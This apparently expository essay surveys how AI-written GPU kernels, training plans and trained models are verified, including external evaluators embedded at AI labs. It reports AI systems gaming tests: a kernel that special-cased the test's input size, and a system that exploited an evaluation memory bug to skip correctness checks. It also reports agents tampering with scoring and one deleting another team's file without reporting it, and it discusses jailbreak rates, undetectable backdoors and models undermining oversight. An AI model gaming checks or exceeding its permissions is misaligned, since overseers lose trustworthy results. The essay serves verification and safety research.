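Developers usually run both versions on random inputs and accept the new kernel if the outputs are close. KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing problems for language models, is typical. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, describe its original check, which used five random inputs of one fixed size and a tolerance of 0.01. Each output had to satisfy:

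|new - reference| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |reference|

This is very loose when the outputs are small. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. For 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, every share is below 0.003, so a kernel that returned only zeros would pass.

Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, studied 82 bugs in open-source kernel libraries and found four main reasons why such tests miss errors:

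- Random inputs rarely hit special values. One kernel should have set all numbers from -0.5 to 0.5 to zero, but it left 0.5 itself unchanged.
- Results can depend on leftover memory. One kernel added its result to a memory cell that it had never set to zero, so it was correct only if the cell happened to contain 0.
- Tests don't look outside the output. One kernel wrote 4,096 numbers where only 64 belonged. The 64 were correct, and the rest overwrote other memory.
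- A wrong formula can stay within the tolerance. One kernel had to recover a variance v from the stored value 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant. Squaring and inverting gives v + ε, so the kernel should have subtracted ε. It added ε instead, which made the variance too large by 2ε.

By Vu and Tan's assessment, even a test of every possible tensor input would expose only 47 of the 82 bugs.

Tightening the tolerance can make a test reject correct runs. Shah and Shrestha cite an experiment in which fitting the tolerance to each operation raised detection of planted errors from 73.2 to 82.4 percent, but the test also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, while the looser test had rejected none.

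A kernel can also pass by exploiting a weakness in the test. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were never negative, so the correct output was always identical to the input. The kernel checked for an input of the test's size and returned it unchanged, passing with a reported speed-up of 374 times.

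### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write GPU kernels. The company reported speed-ups of up to 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, the standard library. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had cheated the evaluation.

Sakana AI said in a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. A recorded pass therefore did not establish that a kernel had computed the right answer, and without that, its speed was meaningless. The company apologized, made its correctness and timing code more robust against many such loopholes, and began revising its results.

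The ABC project carried a similar risk, because the code under evaluation could interfere with the evaluator. The comparison has to run where the kernel can't access it, and a tighter tolerance would not have helped.

Many of Sakana AI's kernels were nevertheless sound on ordinary inputs. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 that the company's archive marked as correct, and 43 failed, not counting tests of number formats the kernels were not designed for. Of these 43, 37 had trouble with input sizes other than the original one, and only one failed the main test of output values.

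### How often wrong kernels pass

Shah and Shrestha's largest audit covered 2,638 AI-written kernels from a public collection whose own pipeline had accepted them. Their verifier tests extreme values, other input sizes and repeated runs. Where it needs a tolerance for a reordered sum, it derives one from the way rounding errors accumulate:

tolerance ≈ 4 × ε × √N × (size of the numbers)

N is the number of additions, and ε is the relative precision of the format, about 10^-7 for 32-bit numbers. For 10,000 additions of numbers near 1, this gives roughly 0.00005, far less than KernelBench's 0.01.

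The verifier found at least one violation in 62.1 percent of the kernels. KernelBench's check accepted 1,487 kernels that the verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. To exclude disputes about tolerances, the researchers separately counted failures that don't depend on them, such as giving different answers on repeated runs, and found these in 39.5 percent of the kernels.

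Most of that 39.5 percent comes from a single test. If an input contains infinity or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation), the reference usually passes it on, but many kernels return an ordinary number instead. Without this test, the share falls to 8.7 percent. These kernels may never have been meant to handle such inputs. But engineers often learn from a NaN that training has gone wrong, and a kernel that hides it removes that warning.

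Shah and Shrestha also examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand. They judged 16 clearly broken, 8 wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and 7 outside the scope of the test. Some of the 1,487 rejections are therefore debatable.

Zhang and colleagues made a smaller change to KernelBench. They kept the input sizes but added tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and -1. These affected 14 percent of the problems. GPT-5.5 still produced at least one passing kernel in five attempts for 98.4 percent of problems. Its average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88 (slower than PyTorch), mainly because the researchers also turned on a standard hardware acceleration in the PyTorch version. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that passed the new tests and still beat PyTorch. The researchers manually checked the kernels that both models flagged and confirmed that four exploited the test.

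Better tests can catch many ordinary mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that random tests with varied sizes and a 64-bit reference caught all nine faulty kernels in a set of 24 and accepted the 15 correct ones. Other pipelines check much less. *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes agents that translate scientific programs between GPU languages. The system counts a translation as equivalent if it finishes normally and its output contains no "FAIL" marker. A language model then audits the results offline to find translations that should not have passed.

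### Comparing formulas instead of numbers

Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, avoids tolerances by treating the inputs as symbols and the arithmetic as exact. It expresses each output as a formula and tests whether the two kernels' formulas are equal. Over the real numbers, reordering a sum doesn't change its value, so any difference between the formulas is a mistake in the program.

Vu and Tan's checker, RACER, works in the same way. One of their examples is a known bug in vLLM, software for running language models. The kernel should have rotated neighboring numbers together, the first with the second, but it paired the first with the third. If c and s are the cosine and sine of the angle, the first output is:

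- in the reference, c*x1 - s*x2
- in the faulty kernel, c*x1 - s*x3

The difference is s*(x2 - x3). The inputs s = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 are a counterexample because they make the difference 1. If every difference had simplified to 0, the kernel would have been correct for all inputs of that size. When RACER's algebra program can't decide, RACER tries exact numbers and then the solver Z3, which can find special values such as the 0.5 that random tests miss.

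Thousands of threads run these kernels at once, and a *data race* occurs if one thread may read a value before another has written it. Both checkers run each thread up to the next point where the threads wait for each other, and record what each has read and written. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no race or deadlock in one order of execution, every other order gives the same formulas, and they checked the key step of the proof in the proof assistant Agda. Volta rejected three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial because they rely on a form of synchronization that NVIDIA no longer guarantees.

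Volta also proved an AI-written convolution kernel correct in 46 seconds; the kernel ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. It proved three matrix multiplication kernels written by Claude Code correct in less than a minute each. Z3 alone could not prove the formulas for FlashAttention, a fast method for computing attention in language models, because they contain exponentials, but Volta's specialized procedure proved them in under three minutes. Volta compares only one block of threads, needs fixed input sizes, and does not support square roots.

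RACER covers all the blocks and sequences of several kernels. Vu and Tan ran it on 2,408 kernels from open-source libraries:

| Result | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent in at least one configuration, no suspected bug | 1,698 | 70.5% |
| Suspected bug | 197 | 8.2% |
| Out of time | 14 | 0.6% |
| Unsupported | 499 | 20.7% |

These runs exposed the 82 bugs described above, of which 76 were new and 41 have been confirmed so far. Volta detected only nine of the 82, mostly because it did not support the kernels' instructions. RACER found 76 of the 82 automatically, and the researchers found the other six by reading kernels on which RACER had given no verdict.

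The references deserve some caution. An AI agent drafted some of them. In other cases, RACER compared a kernel with a different configuration of itself, so a mistake present in both would pass.

### What exact arithmetic hides

Two formulas can be equal over the real numbers and behave very differently on a GPU. For two inputs x and y, the first softmax output is:

e^x / (e^x + e^y)

Careful kernels first subtract the larger input from both inputs, which leaves the exact result unchanged. If x and y are both 100, the careful version returns 0.5. The simple version returns NaN because e^100, about 2.7 × 10^43, is too large for a 32-bit number. A check over the real numbers accepts either version as a replacement for the other.

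An equivalence proof over real numbers can also miss a loss of precision. Volta treats a conversion from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers as if it changed nothing. But a 16-bit running total of ones stops at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, 13.8 percent of the kernels they could test for this failed to keep a 32-bit total. An agent rewarded for speed has a reason to switch to a 16-bit total.

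Compiler settings also affect accuracy. Niketan, Shrivastva and colleagues (2026), in *CrossTL*, measured the error of the sine function on an Apple GPU for inputs up to 10,000. With the default fast setting, one result in a hundred was off by at least 80,263 units in its last binary place, or about 0.5 to 1 percent of its value. With the precise setting, the corresponding error was two units. A symbolic check cannot distinguish the two settings, because the expression is "sin(x)" in both cases.

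Volta and RACER read PTX, the lowest-level NVIDIA instruction language with public documentation. Their results assume that NVIDIA's software translates PTX into machine instructions correctly and that the GPU runs those instructions correctly. The bug in Google's XLA:TPU compiler that affected Claude shows that such assumptions can be false.

### Splitting a training run over thousands of GPUs

Suppose a model splits the calculation 2×4 + 3×5 = 23 between two GPUs. One computes 8 and the other 15, and a communication step adds them. If a programmer forgets this step, each GPU continues with its own partial result. Training may still appear normal, and the error can waste weeks of computing.

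Engineers usually look for such errors by comparing results. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a team that compared the training progress and benchmark scores of its parallel training software with those of a reference implementation. On the MMLU test, for example, the scores were 88.67 and 88.43 percent. Similar scores are reassuring, but the small difference between them could come from either a small mistake or rounding.

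Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, check the plan that assigns operations to GPUs instead. Each tensor (an array of numbers) in the single-device program must equal the combination of its pieces in the parallel one:

t(x) = combine(t₁(x), t₂(x), ...) for every input x

"Combine" means adding the pieces, joining them, or taking any one of several identical copies, depending on how the plan split the tensor. The example adds the pieces.

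The training framework supplies a record of how it split each tensor. TrainVerify uses this record to cut both programs into short stages, and Z3 tries to prove that the two versions of each stage are equivalent, assuming that their inputs match. If every stage passes, the whole plan passes. A wrong entry for an intermediate tensor should make a proof fail, as a wrong register match does in a circuit check. But the entries for the program's inputs and final outputs have to be right, because they are part of the statement being proved.

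A real stage may contain millions of numbers. But every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so TrainVerify checks much smaller tensors and relies on a mathematical proof that the result carries over to full size. This keeps the solver's work manageable:

| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 512 | 12 minutes |
| Llama3-405B | 8,192 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3-671B | 2,048 | 9 hours |

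Lu and colleagues also reproduced 14 real bugs from three training frameworks in small plans, and TrainVerify caught each within a minute. It also found new errors in the framework nnScaler. In one, a plan split a text into pieces but did not split the table of word positions to match, so every piece was treated as the beginning of a text.

TrainVerify assumes that each kernel and communication library matches its mathematical definition. It does not cover rounding, data races inside kernels, or errors in managing memory buffers. Some training programs depart from the reference on purpose, for example by limiting which machines can process a word to reduce communication. Users can have TrainVerify check the exact version of such a step, but the proof then doesn't cover the step that runs.

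*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) compares two programs by applying rewriting rules to both and collecting all the equivalent forms until the rules produce nothing new. Developers can add rules, but the result then depends on those rules being correct. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares versions of a model written in different frameworks and searches for the necessary rules during the check.

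### Which checks could gate a pipeline today

| | Volta | RACER | TrainVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | One thread block of a kernel | Whole kernel | Training plan |
| Time | Under 3 minutes in all tests | 6 seconds on average for 40 correct kernels | 12 minutes to 9 hours |
| Data races | Detected | Detected | Not covered |
| Rounding | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hardware faults | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

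RACER is fast enough to check every new kernel, and a pipeline could use the simple version whenever it fails to get a proof, much as Axon does when its checker rejects an optimization. At RACER's current coverage, about three in ten of the production kernels would be replaced. The share could be higher for AI-written kernels that use the newest instructions. Each proof covers only the input sizes and launch settings that RACER checked, so the pipeline would need another proof, or the simple kernel, for any others.

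Nine hours is short compared with a training run of several weeks, so TrainVerify could check every large run before it starts. The main obstacle is compatibility, because TrainVerify works with nnScaler, and other frameworks would have to supply the same kind of graph and splitting record. Each new operation also needs a mathematical definition. Lu and colleagues wrote 40 of these in 32 hours. If an agent both invents and defines an operation, someone else should review the definition, because it becomes part of the reference.

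Neither gate would replace numerical tests. A kernel that passes RACER still needs tests with large values, long sums and NaN, preferably against a 64-bit reference and in a process that the kernel can't alter.

Hardware faults require checks during the run, because a correct plan can't prevent a GPU from making an error. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record fingerprints of a model's behavior during training and occasionally ask the trainer to replay part of the run. They tested this on language models of up to 2 billion parameters. More checks make the method more likely to reject a bad run, but not certain to, so it offers weaker assurance than a proof. However, it examines the computation that took place. Replaying a faulty program could repeat its mistake, so the method would complement a check of the plan.

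## Trained models: artifacts without a reference

A correct training plan, run on correct kernels, performs the computation its engineers intended. This computation produces a file of *weights*, often billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Engineers can use an equivalence checker to compare a netlist with its RTL, but they have no counterpart of the RTL to compare the weights with.

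### What the weights could be compared with

The training data is one candidate for a reference, but many functions fit the same examples, so the data alone doesn't determine which answer to a new question is right. For example, x² and 3x - 2 both give 1 when x is 1 and 4 when x is 2, but when x is 3 they give 9 and 7.

Another candidate for a reference is the training recipe, meaning the code, the data and the random starting values. Someone could repeat the run and compare the two sets of weights, allowing for rounding. Liu and Sharma's replays do this for parts of a run. The comparison checks the process, so it can show that the weights came from the stated recipe, but if the recipe rewards a model for cheating, a faithful run still produces a model that cheats.

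People mostly want to know whether the model behaves safely. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety test as essentially the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" An equivalence check would need a function that gives the right output for every input, and nobody has written one. In many cases, the input doesn't even determine the right output, which depends on facts outside the message. One of Anthropic's examples is a request for the appropriate dose of a drug, which a nurse and a person planning an overdose could send in the same words.

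Refinement is a weaker condition, requiring only that every behavior of the model is allowed. "Never explain how to make a nerve agent" is a rule of this kind. But a checker would need a precise definition of the forbidden texts, and deciding whether a vague hint counts as an explanation takes judgment. In practice, people or other language models make that judgment, and there is no proof that they never accept a forbidden text.

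### Compressed models

A model does have a reference if it is meant to replace another model. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. If a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.4, an input of 10 contributes 4.0 instead of 3.7, so exact equivalence fails. A looser condition allows a difference of up to δ:

|original(x) - compressed(x)| ≤ δ for every permitted x

A checker can connect both networks to the same input and bound the difference between their outputs, much as a miter joins two circuits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes VNN-LIB 2.0, a new format for such checks that can refer to several networks at once.

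Even with a small δ, compression can change what a language model writes. Suppose the original gives "yes" a score of 2.01 and "no" a score of 2.00. If compression changes each score by 0.01, "no" can come out ahead, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. The condition guarantees the same word only if the gap between the two best scores is larger than 2δ.

Even a model that perfectly matches the original deserves only as much trust as the original, because an equivalent copy of a deceptive model is also deceptive.

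### Proving narrow properties

Researchers can also prove individual properties of a network without comparing it with a second network. The most common such property is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust on a photograph of a cat if it still classifies the photograph as "cat" after any change that alters each pixel by no more than a set amount. The reference is the photograph's correct label, and the proof covers every image within the limit.

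The leading tools calculate bounds on each neuron and pass them from layer to layer. A tiny network shows how this works:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The claim is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between -1 and 1. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible values for each neuron. Both h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for y, and the check is inconclusive. This bound is too loose because h1 and h2 can't both be 1 for the same x.

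Better tools keep track of x by using straight lines as bounds. Between -1 and 1, h1 is at most (1 + x)/2 and h2 is at most (1 - x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1, which proves the claim.

In larger networks, the lines are often too loose as well. The tool then splits the problem into cases, in this example x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. In the first case, h2 is 0 and h1 equals x, so the bounds become exact. This method, *branch and bound*, can settle hard questions, but each additional neuron it splits may double the number of cases.

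Two networks can therefore compute the same function even though one is much harder to verify. Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more neurons can be either zero or positive, so the verifier has more cases to check. Circuit checkers have a similar problem with multipliers built in different ways.

These are some of the networks in the 2026 competition:

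| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million weights | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |
| Image transformers | 2 or 3 layers | The label survives changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value |
| Text classifiers | 128 hidden neurons | Every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 neurons in each of 45 networks | Ten rules about when to advise which turn |

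VGG16 was the largest of these. DeepSeek-V3, whose training plan TrainVerify checked, has 671 billion weights, almost 5,000 times as many as VGG16. The transformers were also far simpler than those in language models, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make verification easier. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a 2026 paper, adapts methods for splitting up large training runs for use in verification. This could help with size, but it would not provide a formula for honesty.

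The text classifiers show how easily the meaning of a property becomes uncertain. One of them detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a question and drew the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it, and the proof doesn't cover the model that produced the numbers.

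Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. One image classifier in the competition was trained this way and labeled 85.4 percent of its test images correctly. The verifier could prove the label robust for only 60.3 percent of the images, and had reached no answer for another 14.3 percent after 1,000 seconds. It considered only changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range, which a person would hardly notice.

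### How reliable the verifiers are

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties in the main part of the competition and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, came second. It proved or disproved 3,108 properties, 56 fewer than the winner.

Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. These counts include counterexamples that a tool reported but failed to supply. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The designers of two benchmarks built them so that the answers are known. One of these turns 100 random Boolean formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks.

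As with GPU kernels, rounding adds doubt, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. The organizers therefore run each counterexample through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives full points, but the organizers don't use the result to declare another tool's proof wrong. In borderline cases, a network could still violate a proved property when it runs on different hardware.

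The competition does not yet require certificates for proofs, though its organizers call this a long-term goal. Until it does, the trusted base includes the whole verifier.

Some researchers verify statements about a network's internal workings instead of its answers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for small pretrained language models, about the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It examines *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine which words influence one another. For example, it can certify that a head gives its highest score to the same word for every input in a set representing several paraphrases. Such a result can support an explanation of how a model works, but someone still has to connect the head's behavior to safety.

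### What a clean test record establishes

For large models, most evidence comes from tests. Suppose a model handles 10,000 independent test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 - p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest rate that the test leaves plausible:

(1 - p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03 percent

If a model passes all 10,000 of its tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing them all. At that rate, a model that answers a billion similar requests could still fail 300,000 times. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developers would need about three million tests without a failure.

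The calculation also depends on how the developers ran the tests:

- **Independence.** A hundred rewordings of each of 100 questions provide less evidence than 10,000 separate questions.
- **Fresh tests.** If the developers retrain the model until it passes the same 10,000 cases, the clean record no longer measures how it handles new ones.
- **A reliable judge.** If the judge notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 0.06 percent.
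- **The same distribution.** The bound applies to requests drawn in the same way as the tests. It says nothing about a kind of request that the tests left out.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A model that detects a test may behave differently in real use, and attackers choose unusual requests. Random tests would almost never find a flaw that appears only after a secret phrase. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that in some kinds of models a trainer can plant flaws that no efficient inspection can find.

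### Measured cheating rates

The security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own safety tests in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

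The tracker also measures how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The highest cheating rate Faisal reports is 62.8 percent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between that rate and the low ones is far too large to be chance. The low rates need more caution, because repeated runs of one scenario reveal little about other scenarios. Even if a model never cheated in 25 independently chosen scenarios, its cheating rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as 11 percent, by the same calculation as above.

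These tests check the artifact, since Gray Swan runs the finished model and doesn't examine how the company trained it. The company keeps its test cases private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't judge whether each scenario measures what it should.

A failure rate for one attempt can also understate the risk from a persistent attacker. In a public competition in November 2026, Gray Swan found GPT-6.1 Terra the hardest model to break, with 0.3 percent of attacks succeeding. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

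### Examining products instead of minds

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a way to avoid having to judge a powerful general system. Drexler describes AI development as a collection of services, each with a limited task, such as designing a chip or writing a program. Some services develop other services. People can examine each product before anyone uses it, and advanced AI doesn't have to be one agent with long-term goals of its own.

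Compilers and proofs fit this description well. But when a service's product is another trained model, examining it leads back to the missing reference.

Another objection is economic. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act by themselves would outperform those that only give advice, which would push companies to build agents. Developments since then support this argument. Agents now do much of the development work that Drexler assigned to separate services, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

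Drexler had also considered whether AI systems might collude against their users. He argued that developers could make this difficult by having systems with different knowledge and goals check one another. This works less well if the systems come from the same company or learned from the same data, because they may share errors. It also requires a judge that can tell a good objection from a bad one.

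### A model of the world as the reference

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building the missing reference. The approach has three parts: a *world model* that describes how the AI's environment responds to its actions, a *safety specification* that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* that provides a "quantitative safety guarantee". The guarantee can be a proof or, for example, a bound on the probability of harm.

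For example, suppose a cart is driving toward a wall. In the world model, it can slow down by 2 meters per second every second. The specification is that it must never hit the wall. At 6 meters per second, the cart needs 9 meters to stop, so the verifier can require the controller to start braking at least 9 meters away. It then proves that every state in which the cart has enough room to stop leads only to other such states. Like the invariants for circuits, this proof covers a run of any length.

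Now suppose the floor is wet and the cart can slow down by only 1 meter per second every second. It then needs 18 meters to stop and hits the wall, although the proof about the world model is still correct.

The neural-network competition contains real examples on this scale. One benchmark has nine control tasks, each with a state described by two to six numbers. The verifier has to show that a set of states is safe and that the system never leaves it. In another benchmark, the world model is a small neural network trained to imitate the physics of a simplified flying drone. A proof then applies to the network, and someone has to show separately that the network is close enough to a real drone.

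Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the most serious AI risks involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Dickson also doubted that people could measure the world precisely enough to supply a model with its starting data. Writing the specification is just as difficult, because although "don't hit the wall" is easy to formalize, "don't harm anyone" would require a definition of harm.

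Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system, and the model can be deliberately pessimistic. In the example, it could allow for any floor from dry to wet, but the cart would then have to start braking 18 meters away and would be slower. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, a model that allowed for every way they might react might rule out every useful answer.

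Research since 2024 has made progress on parts of the problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents can learn world models that can be formally analyzed. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error of a learned model and used such models to improve an agent's behavior with a safety guarantee. The paper presents the complete system only as a vision. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates and lead to unsafe decisions.

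Other work limits the guarantee to what can be specified today. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses Lean to verify the ordinary computations around a language model, but not the model itself. Of the 46 results it checked, 17 rely on no axioms. The rest rely on Lean's standard axioms, and some also rely on assumptions the system states explicitly, including judgments by people or AI models. Readers can therefore see what must be trusted, but a wrong judgment can still lead to a wrong result.

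### What evaluators inside the companies check

AI companies cannot wait for a complete specification, so they have begun to let outsiders examine how they build and use their models. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, explains why testing the final model is not enough. A dangerous model may cause harm inside the company long before its release, for example by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo Research adds that tests of the final model could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development.

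Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). This access lets METR check both the models and the process behind them.

Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the evaluators can observe training, follow decisions and talk to employees, so this arrangement covers both as well. No standards exist yet for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it. The funding also creates a conflict of interest, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports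 that Anthropic itself considers pooled or government funding better.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. Two of them have described their tasks in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. The team examines training, tests and internal use, so it checks both the artifact and the process. It will also ask whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning if a model did try to undermine those controls.

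The other, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. The review evaluates the tests, which are part of the development process, so a good result would not by itself show that any particular model is safe.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September.

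OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring developers to document, in a structured form, why they believe any frontier reinforcement-learning run is safe before it continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, a complete argument about risk supported by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power. The company calls this an aspiration and admits that such arguments are hard to make equally rigorous for AI. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents, so they mainly concern the process.

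OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards applied after training: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The alignment tests examine the model, while containment and monitoring limit the damage if those tests miss something.

A safety case could give evaluators something to compare a system with. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. For example, an evaluator can test the claim "our monitoring covers every internal use of the model" by looking for an unmonitored use, since a single one would disprove it. But the developer chooses the claims, so the list may leave out the most important risk even if evaluators confirm every claim on it.

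Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which is a question about the process. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe much of what was missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, whereas anyone can download the Riemann proof and run a checker on it.
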